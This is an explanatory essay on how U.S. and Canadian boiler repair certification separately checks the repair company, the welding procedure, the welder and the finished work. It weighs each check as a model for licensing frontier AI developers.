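# Boiler repair certification as a model for licensing AI developers: certifying the organisation, the individual and the work

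## What a boiler repair stamp certifies, and why it is compared with AI licensing

The R stamp is the mark that authorised companies in the United States and Canada put on a boiler or pressure vessel after repairing or altering it. A pressure vessel is a closed container that holds gas or liquid under pressure. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors (the National Board) authorises a company by granting it an R certificate and lends it a steel stamp. To get the certificate, a company needs a quality system, which is a set of written procedures, responsibilities and records for making sure its work meets the rules.

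Governments are deciding how to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would license or audit the company instead of approving each model. Boiler repair is a useful comparison because its rules treat the company, the worker, the method and the job separately. The rules also cover changes to equipment already in use, which is relevant because AI developers frequently change their models.

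### One repair and four checks

Suppose corrosion has thinned part of the steel shell of a hospital boiler in Washington State. A contractor proposes to cut out the thin area and weld in a new plate. This is a repair because it restores the boiler to a safe condition within its original design. Raising the boiler's permitted pressure would be an alteration because it changes the rating.

Before the contractor can take the job, either a National Board representative or the local boiler authority visits the company to review its quality system, as the National Board's *R Certificate of Authorization* page explains. The welding procedure specifies which metals and filler to use and how much heat to apply. The contractor normally proves the procedure by welding a sample and testing its strength. The contractor also gives the welder a practical test to show that he or she can make sound welds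 within stated limits. Finally, a repair inspector checks the finished work and signs the report. This inspector holds a National Board commission and works for an Authorized Inspection Agency, an outside body that is often an insurer or the state.

The contractor therefore runs two of the four checks itself. Outsiders examine the resulting work and the system that is supposed to keep the contractor's checks reliable. The inspector is not fully independent, because the contractor must keep an inspection agreement with an agency to hold the certificate.

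The National Board's *Certificate of Authorization* (2025) for Perry Baromedical, a company in Riviera Beach, Florida, lists the company's name and address and limits its scope to repairs of metallic items, in the shop and in the field, from November 2025 to November 2028. It doesn't name any welder, welding procedure or job, so a customer can use it to confirm that the company is authorised to do repairs, but not to judge whether a particular repair was done well.

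The stamp on a repaired boiler is a stronger claim. According to the National Board's *About Us* page, it means that the work met strict requirements and that a commissioned inspector verified this. People easily confuse the two claims, and the certifying bodies try to prevent this. In their joint guide to reviews, the National Board (2026) and ASME state that they do not "approve," "rate," or "endorse" any item or activity.

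### Whose stamp it is, and who makes it compulsory

The National Board issues the R stamp to the companies it certifies to repair boilers and pressure vessels, though people in the trade often call it the "ASME R stamp". The National Board also publishes the National Board Inspection Code (NBIC), whose Part 3 governs repairs and alterations. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, writes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which governs the construction of new equipment, and certifies the manufacturers who build to it. The mistake is understandable because repair welders work to the welding rules in Section IX of ASME's code, and a company that wants both certificates can have both reviews done in one visit.

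The National Board also commissions the individual inspectors and accredits the agencies that employ them, so the same body issues both the repair company's certificate and the credentials of the person who checks its work. The Board has close ties to government because its members are the chief boiler inspectors of most states and provinces and many large cities. But it and ASME are both private, not-for-profit organisations, so neither can make it illegal to repair a boiler without a stamp.

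The legal requirement to hold an R certificate comes from states, provinces and cities. Washington's administrative code (*WAC 296-104-503*) allows only organisations with a valid R certificate to repair ordinary non-nuclear boilers, and requires them to follow NBIC Part 3. A contractor repairing a hospital's boiler there would also have to give the state a controlled copy of its quality manual before starting mechanical work.

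The National Board maintains a synopsis of boiler laws in other places. According to its Alaska entry, last updated or reviewed in November 2022, the state requires the R stamp along with other requirements. High-pressure boilers need an inspection every year and a state certificate that lasts twelve months. Anyone who welds on a boiler that needs state certification must also get a tracer number from the state. Alaska accepts inspections by insurance company inspectors in place of its own, and insurers must notify the state if they suspend cover because of dangerous conditions. This makes insurers, who have money at stake if a boiler fails, part of the enforcement system.

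The law also determines how much of the private codes applies. Alaska's entry lists the 2013 edition of the ASME code, years behind the current one, while Alberta's regulation adopts new editions automatically. Alabama exempts boilers operated by public utilities and insured boilers used in manufacturing processes. A state can be strict about who welds a boiler without regulating who operates it. Alaska, for example, does not require operators to have a licence.

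### How the codes came about

Insurers set standards for boilers before most governments did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB, was founded in 1866 and says its "Hartford Standards" soon became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. But explosions continued, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 in the United States in 1880 alone.

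The boiler explosion that changed the law happened on 20 March 1905 at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. (ASME's histories put it on 10 March.) The boiler tore through the four-storey building, which collapsed and burned. In *The Grover Disaster* (2018), Canavan counts 58 dead and 150 injured, and blames an overworked boiler that had served three floors before the owner added a fourth. But at the time, C. E. Roberts, an inspection manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover" (quoted in J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel*, 2015).

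That conclusion suited the company, which made its money inspecting boilers. But if Roberts was right, more frequent inspection would not have saved the factory, and only rules about how to build boilers could have. Massachusetts later set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which drafted three pages of rules that, among other things, limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference". ASME helped to overcome their resistance, and the state passed its Act Relating to the Operation and Inspection of Steam Boilers in 1907.

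Other states wrote their own rules, and a manufacturer who sold across state lines had to satisfy all of them. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a single boiler with twenty-two stamps on it. In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write a common code. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, two professors and an insurance engineer. The committee published the code in 1915, though some of the people it would bind protested. One Philadelphia engineer complained to ASME of "propaganda" for state control of boiler design. The first edition had 114 small pages. By ASME's count the 2001 edition had more than 16,000, and 49 states and every Canadian province have written parts of the code into law.

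Even with a common code, the states lacked a common standard for inspectors. Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, founded the National Board with six other chief inspectors on 2 December 1919 to create one. The National Board's own history quotes his aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp." States adopted the standard quickly. By 1925, California's rules required a score of 75% on the National Board's examination, according to slides from the California Department of Industrial Relations.

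The United States had national rules for building boilers long before it had a national certificate for the companies that repair them. The R stamp dates only from 1975, sixty years after the first ASME code. The NBIC, often dated to 1946, appeared in instalments. Scribner (2021), in *NBIC Diamond Anniversary*, lists an introduction in 1945, three or four chapters on laws and inspection in 1946, the chapter on repairs in 1947 and a complete first edition in 1951.

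### The AI terms

Training produces an AI model. The developer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and other data, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training that gives an existing model a new skill or changes how it responds. A system prompt is written instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before the user's conversation. Editing it can change the model's behaviour within minutes without changing the weights.

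An evaluation is a test of a model, for example of whether it would help someone make a weapon. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and deciding what safeguards they need.

The four checks on a boiler repair have rough counterparts in AI development. The developer's safety framework, with the records and responsibilities behind it, resembles the contractor's quality system. The training and testing methods resemble the welding procedure, the staff who carry them out resemble the welders, and the model resembles the finished work.

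The comparison fits the company fairly well, the individual less well and the work least well. A sample weld is good evidence about the next weld because steel behaves much the same way each time under the same heat. Nobody has equally good grounds for expecting a training method that produced one well-behaved model to produce another. The plate in the hospital boiler also stays as the inspector saw it until it corrodes or somebody cuts it, whereas a developer can fine-tune a model or rewrite its system prompt the day after the evaluations end.

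### Earlier lessons from steam

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers on domestic AI safety rules frequently borrow from nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Boilers are a less usual comparison, but writers have used steam technology as a lesson for software before, mostly because of one essay.

*High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) compared the two technologies when engineers were starting to use computers to control dangerous machinery. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the essay in full in 2021. Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, begins by noting that steam engines improved much faster than boilers. Engineers understood what steam did in the cylinder long before they understood why boilers burst. They added safety valves, and lead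 plugs meant to melt when the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Engineers had designed these devices while the causes of explosions were poorly understood, and had assumed that operators would behave sensibly even when they had a financial reason to override them. Owners and operators took most of the blame for the explosions.

Leveson saw the same pattern in software, where inventions ran ahead of the science, and engineers adopted, and regulators sometimes required, safety techniques before anyone had shown that they worked. One remedy was to keep critical programs simple. Ontario Hydro's computerised shutdown system for a nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough to verify by formal methods, while the system proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000. That advice does not apply to a large AI model, which has no short version that an engineer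 could read.

Leveson's argument about people and standards applies better to AI. Many American government standards required a licensed professional engineer in certain posts, such as lead engineer, on critical projects, and made that person accept responsibility for the work. They set no similar requirement for software engineers on the same projects. Leveson wanted minimum levels of competence, but warned that a badly written standard can move responsibility from the manufacturer to an agency with much less control over the product. She preferred flexible standards that set general criteria and let competent, personally responsible engineers choose the method. Of the four checks, she would put more weight on the check of the welder and less on the check of the welding procedure.

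The security technologist Bruce Schneier had long favoured making software companies liable for damage, but he recommended an essay that used high-pressure steam engines to argue for regulation instead (Schneier, 2005, *Regulation, Liability, and Computer Security*).

More recently, steamboat law has been cited in legal argument over Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on very large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The argument rests on three Acts of Congress. The Steamboat Act of 1838 had district judges appoint inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but it defined neither word, and standards varied by region. The Act of 1852 listed permitted boiler materials, required pressure tests and introduced licences for pilots and engineers, but left inspection to local officials. Congress did not create a central Steamboat Inspection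 Service, with uniform qualifications for its inspectors, until 1871. On this reading, the California bill repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving crucial details for an agency and a board to settle later. The proposed remedy is AI law that is specific, has a central and expert regulator, and covers how people use the technology as well as how companies build it.

But the same argument also counts against Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which was very specific. It limited road vehicles to two miles per hour in towns and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of them. Parliament took three decades to undo it. Neither case does much to show legislators which details will last.

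Leveson also views the 1852 Act more favourably, crediting it with correcting the problems of steamboat boilers. The counterexample in the legal argument is the Sultana, a Mississippi steamboat that exploded in 1865, killing more than 1,500 people. Both accounts could be right if accidents became rarer while enforcement stayed patchy.

Neither Leveson's essay nor the legal argument is about certifying repairs, though the case of the Sultana is closely related. Before its last voyage, a boilermaker refused to patch one of its boilers without a more extensive repair, then gave in under pressure from the crew. According to ASME, nobody ever established the cause of the explosion, so the patch may not be to blame. For a boiler on land in Washington State today, the boilermaker's firm would need an R certificate, and an inspector from outside the firm would have to accept the patch.

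## The R certificate: how a repair company gets, keeps and uses it

A company needs a contract with an inspection agency before it applies for an R certificate, because the National Board asks for the first page of that contract with the application. The company also needs a written quality system, the current NBIC and a copy of the construction code for the equipment it plans to repair. The full conditions are in National Board procedure NB-415, *Accreditation of Repair Organizations*.

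Each shop normally needs its own certificate. However, a company repairing equipment that it alone owns or operates can work at several sites in the same area under one certificate if the National Board approves in writing, according to the joint guide to reviews that the Board publishes with ASME (National Board, 2026).

The certificate costs $1,150 for three years, and a new holder pays another $150 for the loan of the steel stamp. After the application arrives, the National Board decides who will carry out the review and invoices the company separately for any review fee or deposit. The company must also pay its inspection agency and buy the construction codes, though applicants now get an electronic NBIC free. A company that withdraws its application pays $575.

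### What goes in the manual

The company describes its quality system in a manual, which the review team checks against 27 headings on a report form from the National Board (2025). Some headings are administrative, such as title page and sample forms. Others cover design, repair methods, materials, welding, heat treatment, testing, instrument calibration, work away from the shop and custody of the stamp.

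A senior manager has to sign and date a statement of authority. It gives the people in charge of quality the freedom to identify problems and provide solutions, and it commits management to supporting them. A quality manager who rejects a weld delays a job that the company wants to finish. The signed statement doesn't remove this conflict, but the quality manager can cite management's commitment when a supervisor wants the boiler back in service.

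The section on materials must explain how the company identifies the metal already in the boiler, and how it orders, checks and marks new metal. In the hospital repair, someone would compare the new plate with the purchase order and any test report from the supplier. If a worker cuts the plate in two, both pieces need identifying marks, because the wrong grade of steel can look like the right one.

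For welding, the manual covers who writes the procedures, how welders get their instructions and how the company stores welding rods, some of which absorb moisture. It also covers the log that shows whether each welder's qualification is still current. The inspector may call for a new test of any welder or procedure.

Under the NBIC, a nonconformity is a departure from the construction code, local law or the company's own quality system, whereas ASME counts only departures from the construction code. A welder who makes a perfect weld in breach of the company's procedure has therefore still created a nonconformity under the NBIC. The manual must make somebody responsible for deciding what to do about each nonconformity, and that person can order a repair or accept the item as it is with a technical justification.

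Records matter because a boiler can easily outlast the job file. A manufacturer's data report describes how an item was built, but ASME requires manufacturers to keep these reports for only three years for many pressure vessels and five years for power boilers. The National Board permanently keeps the reports registered with it, and attaches registered repair reports to the original data report so that an inspector can see what earlier contractors did.

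The manual assigns all these duties to job titles, not to named people. The reviewers check that the people now in those jobs know enough to do them. But the company can replace its quality manager the following month without rewriting the manual, and the National Board's list of changes that a company must report includes no staff changes except a change of contact person.

### The review

The review team includes at least a leader and a representative of the company's own inspection agency. If the local boiler authority sends a representative to a review that it isn't leading, that person's recommendation counts equally.

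The team normally spends the first day on the manual, away from the company's premises. On the second day it visits the shop, meets the managers and starts watching people work. (The National Board wants meals and breaks kept to a minimum.)

The company has to demonstrate every part of its system to some extent. If it has a job under way that falls under the codes, the team must include that job in its review. Otherwise the company can use a mock-up, provided it does the paperwork as if the job were real. The report form has a box for new fabrication next to the boxes for repair and alteration, so a shop could apparently qualify to repair old boilers by building something new. That is a weaker test, because a repairer has to work with old metal that somebody else chose.

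When a company combines the R review with its ASME review, one piece of work can serve for both. In the scheme's early years, holders of most ASME certificates could apply for the R stamp without demonstrating their system on a real or simulated repair; only companies without such a certificate had to do so. Today the National Board requires an on-site review for the R certificate from ASME certificate holders too.

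Reviewers sometimes find that the shop does not follow its manual. The company must then revise the manual to describe what its people actually do. This makes the manual accurate enough for an inspector to use, but it also lets a company pass by weakening its written procedures to match its practice, as long as it still meets the code.

The team tells the company about problems as it finds them, so that the company can correct them before the final meeting. Under the joint guide, the team can recommend a certificate only once the company has closed every deficiency. The National Board's report form also allows the team to recommend a certificate with a follow-up by the inspection agency within 30 days, or to recommend another review. The National Board makes the final decision, which the company can appeal.

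A pass therefore shows that the company could meet the standard after the reviewers had pointed out what was wrong. It is weaker evidence of what the company did before the review. At shops already operating, the team leader has to check this earlier work by reviewing it, deciding whether a deficiency is isolated or systemic, and estimating how many affected items have already left the shop.

The National Board does not appear to publish how many applicants it refuses or how many certificates it revokes, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers keep bad companies out or mostly coach them until they pass. It does have a public directory of certified companies. It also says that more than 5,000 repair organisations in over 60 countries use the NBIC, which is the closest published figure to a total number of certificate holders.

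### From the inspector's agreement to the stamp

Even with its certificate, the hospital's contractor cannot start replacing the corroded plate until a repair inspector has accepted the proposed repair. Some states also involve the owner. Under the Virginia Administrative Code's *Repairs and alterations*, the boiler's owner or user must first notify an inspector, who can advise on the method and extent of the repair. That inspector or the inspector's agency must later accept the finished work.

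The contractor draws up a checklist of the steps in the job, which the trade calls a traveler because it accompanies the work. Before work begins, the inspector marks the steps he or she wants to check. At some of these, called hold points, work has to stop until the inspector has looked. In this case the inspector might want to see the new plate in position before anyone welds it.

The contractor cuts out the thin steel, fits the plate and assigns a qualified welder and an approved procedure. A mark beside each weld, or a map of the welds, shows who made it. The contractor's own staff examine the result, carry out any pressure test and sign the checklist. If they find a defect that needs more welding, the inspector gets a chance to add hold points.

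The contractor then fills in the National Board's *Form R-1 Report of Repair* (2021), which is two pages long. The first page identifies the boiler, its owner, its original manufacturer and the year it was built. It also gives the edition of the NBIC that the contractor followed, the original construction code and the code used for the repair. The same page includes a description of the work, the test pressure and a list of replacement parts.

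The second page has two certificates. In the first, the contractor's representative certifies that the materials, construction and workmanship conform to the NBIC. In the second, the inspector certifies that he or she has inspected the work and that it complies. Both certify only "to the best of my knowledge and belief". The form has no space for the welder's name, so finding out who made a weld means checking the mark on the steel or the contractor's files.

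The contractor applies the R stamp to the boiler's nameplate. The Washington Administrative Code also requires it to send the state the R-1 and the signed checklist within 45 days of finishing the physical work. Registering the R-1 with the National Board is optional in some places and required in others.

The repair inspector's duties end when the repair is complete, according to a National Board committee paper on repairs to a type of heat-resistant steel. Later checks fall to the agency that inspects the boiler in service, which may not be the repair inspector's agency. If the new weld cracks after two years, the person who accepted it may never hear about it.

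### Routine repairs and alterations

Calling an inspector to every stage of a very small job, such as replacing a short length of narrow tube, would be wasteful. The NBIC therefore allows companies to do routine repairs without involving the inspector during the work or applying the stamp. The local authority must accept the arrangement, and the company's manual must set out which jobs qualify and how the company controls them. The company still fills in an R-1, with "Routine Repairs" in the remarks, and in Washington it must still send the form to the state.

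Alterations need more design work. If the hospital wanted to run its boiler at a higher pressure, someone would have to calculate whether the shell, welds and openings could take it. A company that wants its certificate to cover alterations must therefore show the review team a design package. The National Board also offers a "design only" certificate, which does not require the company to build or repair anything during the review.

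An alteration doesn't have to involve physical work. *NVIC 11-92* (1992), a U.S. Coast Guard circular that covers National Board repairs, defines alterations to include any increase in the maximum pressure or design temperature, "whether or not any work is performed". Lowering the minimum temperature also counts if the metal would then need extra mechanical tests. A rule like this is worth considering for AI because a developer can give a model a much riskier job without changing its weights.

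The company reports an alteration on a different form, the R-2. If the manufacturer registered the original data report with the National Board, the company must also register the R-2. This requirement is stricter than the general rule for repairs. Under the National Board's *Guide for Completing Form R-2, Report of Alteration, NB-229*, the company numbers its registered forms in sequence and keeps a log of them, so a missing report leaves a gap in the sequence.

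Specialists still disagree about which jobs are repairs and which are alterations. In July 2022 a National Board subgroup discussed whether to treat a lap patch as a repair instead of an alteration. To make a lap patch, the welder fixes a plate over the damaged area instead of cutting the damage out. One idea was to create a new type of R stamp, or a new division of the certificate, for such work.

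### Keeping the certificate

To renew its certificate in time, a company has to apply at least six months before the three years are up. If the certificate lapses without an extension, the company cannot repair or alter anything until it has a new one, and after more than 180 days it may get a new R number.

Renewal involves another review, in which the team can check the repair reports in randomly chosen job files. These files are probably the best evidence in the process, because the company did not prepare them as a demonstration. The team also has to record whether the company has used its certificate since the last review. Some companies evidently reach renewal without having repaired anything in three years, so the team has only a practice piece to examine.

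Between reviews, the inspector must accept any change to the manual before the company puts it into effect. This control is stronger than the three-year visit in that it catches changes as they happen. The company must also tell the National Board if it changes its name, its location or the scope of its work. A revised certificate costs $50. The National Board tells the local authority about a change of location, and the new site may need a review.

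When somebody buys a repair company, the National Board gives the new owners a choice. They can keep the old R number and accept full responsibility for all the work done under the existing certificate, or they can apply for a new certificate with a new number.

The National Board can also act between regular reviews. The attendance sheet that review teams use has boxes for audits and investigations as well as reviews. The National Board can also ask for the steel stamp back, because the company only has it on loan.

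### Why the findings stay confidential

The public can find out whether a company has a certificate, but not what the reviewers found. The reviewers may not discuss the results with anyone outside the National Board's staff and appeal committee unless both the company and its inspection agency agree. The reviewers must also return most of the documents they collected.

Keeping the report confidential protects any trade secrets in the company's manual, and a company will probably be more open with reviewers if it knows that competitors won't read their report. But customers learn very little. If the team leader estimates that a fault in the company's system affected twenty boilers, that number goes into the confidential report, and the reviewers don't tell the boilers' owners.

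Confidentiality doesn't have to extend to the government. Washington's boiler authority has each contractor's manual and also receives the signed checklist for each job, so a state-employed inspector can compare what the company promised with what it did. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it depends on the state having enough staff to read what it collects.

### Inspectors who work for the owner

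A large refinery may have hundreds of pressure vessels and repair some of them every week. The National Board lets a company like this employ its own commissioned inspectors once it has accredited the company as an Owner-User Inspection Organization. The inspectors' line of authority must be independent of the managers whose equipment they inspect. The 2019 text of the Washington Administrative Code lets such inspectors accept repairs only on equipment that their own company operates.

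The vessel's owner may also hold an R certificate, so one company could in principle own the vessel and employ both the welder and the inspector who accepts the weld. The company has reason to be careful, because a burst vessel would harm its own staff and property first, and an inspector who knows the plant may notice things that a visitor would miss. But the company also loses money every extra day the plant stands idle, and it pays both the inspector and the plant manager. Safety staff at an AI developer are in much the same position, except that the harm from a bad model could fall mostly on people outside the company.

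### The insurer's incentive

An insurer has good reason to inspect the boilers it covers carefully, because it pays if one explodes. People sometimes use this argument to defend the use of insurance inspectors, but it applies much less clearly to the inspection of repairs.

The inspection agency does not have to be an insurer. The draft 2027 NBIC defines an agency for in-service inspection as either a government boiler authority or an organisation that the National Board has accredited. The accredited organisations include owner-users and, under a proposed addition, federal agencies. None of these would have to pay an insurance claim.

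The agency may also have no policy on the boiler. The repair company signs the inspection agreement, while the hospital chooses its own insurer. If both use the same firm, that firm loses money when its inspector accepts a bad weld. If they use different firms, the inspecting firm still collects its fee from the repair company, but the hospital's insurer pays if the boiler explodes. The repair company can also change agencies, which gives an agency a reason not to be too strict. Virginia's rule reduces this problem, because only the agency that authorised a repair can accept it.

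The National Board's R-1 form weakens the argument further. By signing it, the inspector states that neither the inspector nor the employer gives any warranty on the work or will be liable for any injury, property damage or other loss connected with the inspection. An agency that relied on this wording would expect to pay nothing for a careless inspection unless it also insured the boiler. Even then, it would pay only what the policy covered, and it could raise its premiums afterwards.

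Inspectors also have other reasons to be careful. They need a National Board commission to work. If a review team leader finds that an inspector is not following the rules, the leader is supposed to report it and copy the inspector's supervisor. For many repairs, this threat to the inspector's credentials is probably a stronger incentive than the cost of an explosion. Comparing how often insurers' inspectors and other inspectors reject repairs could test the insurance argument, but the signed R-1 forms record only the repairs that an inspector accepted.

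## The welder: how individuals are tested and how their work is marked

Before anyone can weld the new plate into the hospital boiler, the contractor needs three documents. Section IX of ASME's code sets the rules for all of them.

The welding procedure specification gives the welder's instructions, usually as ranges. The procedure qualification record gives the results from the sample weld, known as a test coupon, used to show that those instructions work. ASME's *Form QW-483 Suggested Format for Procedure Qualification Records (PQR)* (2019) has spaces for the figures recorded during that weld, such as amps, volts and travel speed. The welder's performance qualification records that a particular person made a sound weld and lists the work that person may now do.

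Houle and McGuire (2002) write in *CASTI Guidebook to ASME Section IX* that the biggest source of confusion in Section IX is mixing up the rules for these documents. They wanted ASME to split Section IX into three codes. The word "procedure" adds to the confusion because people use it for both the instructions and the evidence.

### Why the procedure and the welder have separate tests

A joint can fail because the instructions were wrong, or because the welder followed good instructions badly. Heat treatment is an example of the first problem. Sperko (2025) explains in *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2025 Edition* that holding a weld for a long time below the temperature at which the steel changes structure makes the weld and the surrounding metal less tough. A skilled welder can't prevent this, so the contractor must heat-treat the procedure coupon, the test weld used to qualify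 the instructions, for at least 80% of the time the real weld will get.

The introduction to ASME's *Welding, Brazing, and Fusing Qualifications* (2023) states that the procedure test establishes the properties of the joint, "not the skill of the personnel". It also requires the person who welds the test coupon to be sufficiently skilled, which makes a good procedure less likely to fail because of a poor weld. Under the Coast Guard rule in eCFR's *Welder qualification by procedure tests*, a welder whose procedure coupon passes does not need a separate performance test. The contractor's other welders take only the performance test, so a firm with fifty welders can qualify a procedure once.

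Section IX also specifies which changes need a new test. A contractor that changes an essential variable in a procedure must weld and test another coupon, but for a nonessential variable it only has to revise the written instructions. The 1941 edition, which listed sixteen variables for procedures and four for welders, didn't make this distinction, so after any change to a procedure variable the contractor had to qualify the procedure again. Houle and McGuire quote George Fratcher, one of the original committee members, who called that edition "perfect" but admitted that controlling minor changes was neither practical nor enforceable. ASME introduced nonessential variables in 1974, nearly forty years after it first allowed welding on boilers and pressure vessels. By 1998 Section IX had more than 200 variables.

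The list of essential variables is different for the welder, and some of the limits are much looser. Under the 2025 edition, a welder who passes on ordinary carbon steel may also weld many other metals, including stainless steel and Grade 91, a heat-resistant steel that can need careful temperature control. The contractor still needs a procedure proven for Grade 91. In Sperko's example of a similar rule on filler metal, a welder who qualifies with a common welding wire is also qualified to use a coat hanger of the right chemical composition. The assumption is that hand skills carry over from one metal to another better than the properties of the joint do.

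### The test

The welder gets the written procedure and two pieces of steel whose sloping edges form a groove when placed side by side, and fills the groove with weld metal. An examiner looks at the finished weld, and a laboratory then usually cuts two strips across it and bends each into a U. The outside of the curve is the top of the weld in a face bend and the bottom of the groove in a root bend. Thicker test pieces get side bends, which stretch a cross-section of the weld.

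Bending the strip opens flaws that were too tight to see. A strip from an ordinary groove weld fails if it has an opening of more than 1/8 inch (3 mm) in the weld or the heated steel beside it. Cracks at the corners of the strip don't count unless a flaw in the weld caused them. The limits are tighter for overlay, a layer of weld metal that protects a surface from wear or corrosion. Section IX gave both sets of limits in one paragraph until the 2025 edition separated them, and Sperko reports that users occasionally missed the difference.

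The contractor can often use X-rays or ultrasound instead of a bend test. The weld then fails if it has any crack or unfused area, or if trapped slag or gas pores exceed size limits. ASME's *Form QW-484A Suggested Format A for Welder Performance Qualifications (WPQ)* (2017) also has a box for a production weld, so a welder can qualify on a real job instead of a coupon. The welder's test does not measure the joint's strength by pulling it apart, because the procedure record already covers that.

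### What one test allows

Suppose the hospital boiler is a large cylinder lying on its side, with a shell half an inch thick. The new plate is a rectangle in the side of the shell. The contractor tests its welder on half-inch carbon steel plate, standing upright, with the groove running vertically. The welder works upwards, without a backing strip behind the joint, and fills the groove in at least three layers with one type of electrode. Under the 2025 edition, which became mandatory for new qualifications on 1 January 2026, a pass has these results:

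| Variable | In the test | What the welder may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Weld metal | 1/2 inch (13 mm), three layers or more | Any thickness that the procedure allows |
| Position | Vertical groove in plate | Flat and vertical grooves in plate, or in pipe more than 24 inches across |
| Direction | Upwards | Upwards |
| Backing | None | With or without backing |
| Steel | Carbon steel | Carbon, alloy and stainless steels, and many nickel alloys |

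The welder can now make the two upright edges of the patch, but needs a further test with a horizontal groove to make the two level ones. If the corrosion were on the underside of the boiler and the welder had to work from below, the welder would also need an overhead test. The contractor could instead use a single test on a pipe fixed at 45 degrees, which covers every position.

A welder who deposits less than half an inch of weld metal in the test is qualified for twice that amount, so 3/8 inch in the test allows 3/4 inch on the job. Once the test deposit reaches half an inch, with three layers, there is no fixed limit. On the American Welding Society's forum, a user named dragon (2009) asked in *Welder Performance Qualification* whether someone who passed on a 13 mm coupon could really weld any thickness. A reply to Abi, who asked about the same rule, explained that only the maximum in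 the written procedure limits the welder. If the hospital's contractor proved its procedure on half-inch plate, that maximum is one inch.

Before about 2000, a welder had to deposit 3/4 inch of weld metal to qualify for unlimited thickness. The present rule is based on the assumption that a welder who can lay three sound layers can lay thirty, which may be true of technique but ignores fatigue. *How to Write a Welder Performance Qualification Record* points out that an employer that doubts this can set a narrower range than Section IX allows.

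The thickness limit applies to the weld metal, not the plate, according to *For welding performance qualification tests to ASME IX*, a note from the British welding research organisation TWI. A welder who fills the first 1/8 inch of the half-inch coupon with one type of electrode and the other 3/8 inch with another is therefore qualified for 1/4 inch with the first and 3/4 inch with the second. Neither deposit is thick enough to qualify the welder for the unlimited range.

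### The employer as examiner

The contractor runs the welder's qualification test and certifies the result. No state issues the qualification, although it resembles a personal licence. A laboratory can do the bend tests, but the contractor's own representative must be present while the welder makes the test coupon. Gilston (2025), in *QG-106, Personnel Performing Supervision of Weld Test Coupons (Procedure and Performance)*, cites an official ASME interpretation that the contractor can't delegate this supervision to the company doing the testing.

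Since January 2020, Section IX has also required supervisors of new tests to have some qualification themselves. The contractor must appoint them and keep evidence that they understand welding and the code. In *ASME Section IX now requires those who test welders to be qualified*, Sperko (2019) recommends that the supervisor also pass a yearly eye test and fill in a record while the welder works. The supervisor checks the welder's identity document and notes whether anyone moved the coupon during the test, since turning a vertical joint flat would make it much easier to weld.

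The requirement for supervisors is not very demanding. Section IX accepts education, experience or training, and Gilston thinks self-study can be enough if the person can discuss the code and point to the relevant rules. A supervisor's qualification never expires. In a procedure test, the welder may even be the supervisor if he or she meets the requirements.

An employer that needs a welder for a job has a reason to pass a marginal one, though it will have to pay to redo any bad welds the inspector catches. The Coast Guard's rule for ships, eCFR's *Fabricator's responsibility*, makes the manufacturer responsible for its welding and for the cost of the tests, but also requires it to arrange them so that a marine inspector can attend. On land, the repair inspector can check welders' records and demand a new test. Customers may be able to check the records too, since the National Certified Pipe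 Welding Bureau (NCPWB, 2016) cites a piping code that requires employers to show them to the purchaser as well as the inspector.

A welder's qualification is only as reliable as the company's quality system. For example, ASME's (2025) checklist for teams reviewing manufacturers requires the company to identify who ensures that only qualified welders are assigned work. If the company's records are false, an honest inspector may accept a weld by somebody who never passed the test.

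A state could require someone other than the employer to test welders. An article on structural welding in Structure magazine (2014) reports that Washington State requires welders to be certified by the Washington Association of Building Officials after a test at an accredited centre. So a welder on the hospital's steel frame may need a certificate from outside the firm, while the one repairing its boiler takes the employer's test. The association's standard (WABO, 2023) allows certified steel fabrication plants to become test agencies, so even this scheme is not entirely separate from employers. Alaska's tracer number for boiler welders is another form of state control over individuals.

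### How a welder loses a qualification, or takes it elsewhere

A welder's qualification for a process has no fixed expiry date, but it lapses if the welder doesn't use that process for six months. The limit applies to each process separately, so someone who spends the winter using stick electrodes keeps that qualification but can lose the one for gas-shielded welding. The contractor keeps a log showing that each welder has used each process in time. The supervisor of this routine work does not need a test supervisor's qualifications.

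The log records that a welder has used a process but gives little evidence of how well. A welder who passed an overhead test ten years ago and has since made only flat welds with the same process is still qualified to weld overhead. Renewal after a lapse is also lenient, because one successful test coupon, in any position, restores all the welder's previous qualifications for that process. European rules on pressure equipment are stricter. They refer to ISO 9606, which requires an outside body to verify a revalidation every two years, according to TWI (2023). Some European inspection bodies now accept welders with ASME qualifications if their records include a similar two-year check.

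The contractor must also revoke a qualification if there is a specific reason to doubt that the welder can make acceptable welds, but only for the type of work in question. If the hospital's welder keeps leaving slag in vertical joints, the contractor must withdraw the qualification that covers them. To regain it, the welder must pass a test suited to the planned work, so welding an easy flat coupon is not enough. But the employer normally initiates the decision, and it may prefer to move a weak welder to another job without recording why.

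A welder who changes jobs usually has to take the test again, because each organisation is responsible for qualifying its own people. For ship work, however, the Coast Guard lets a qualification move between companies if the officer in charge of marine inspection authorises the transfer, the old employer sends the test and employment records, and the new employer accepts the welder as qualified (FindLaw, *Transfer of performance qualifications*). Pipe contractors reduce retesting by holding joint test events with the pipefitters' union, where several employers can qualify the same welder at once.

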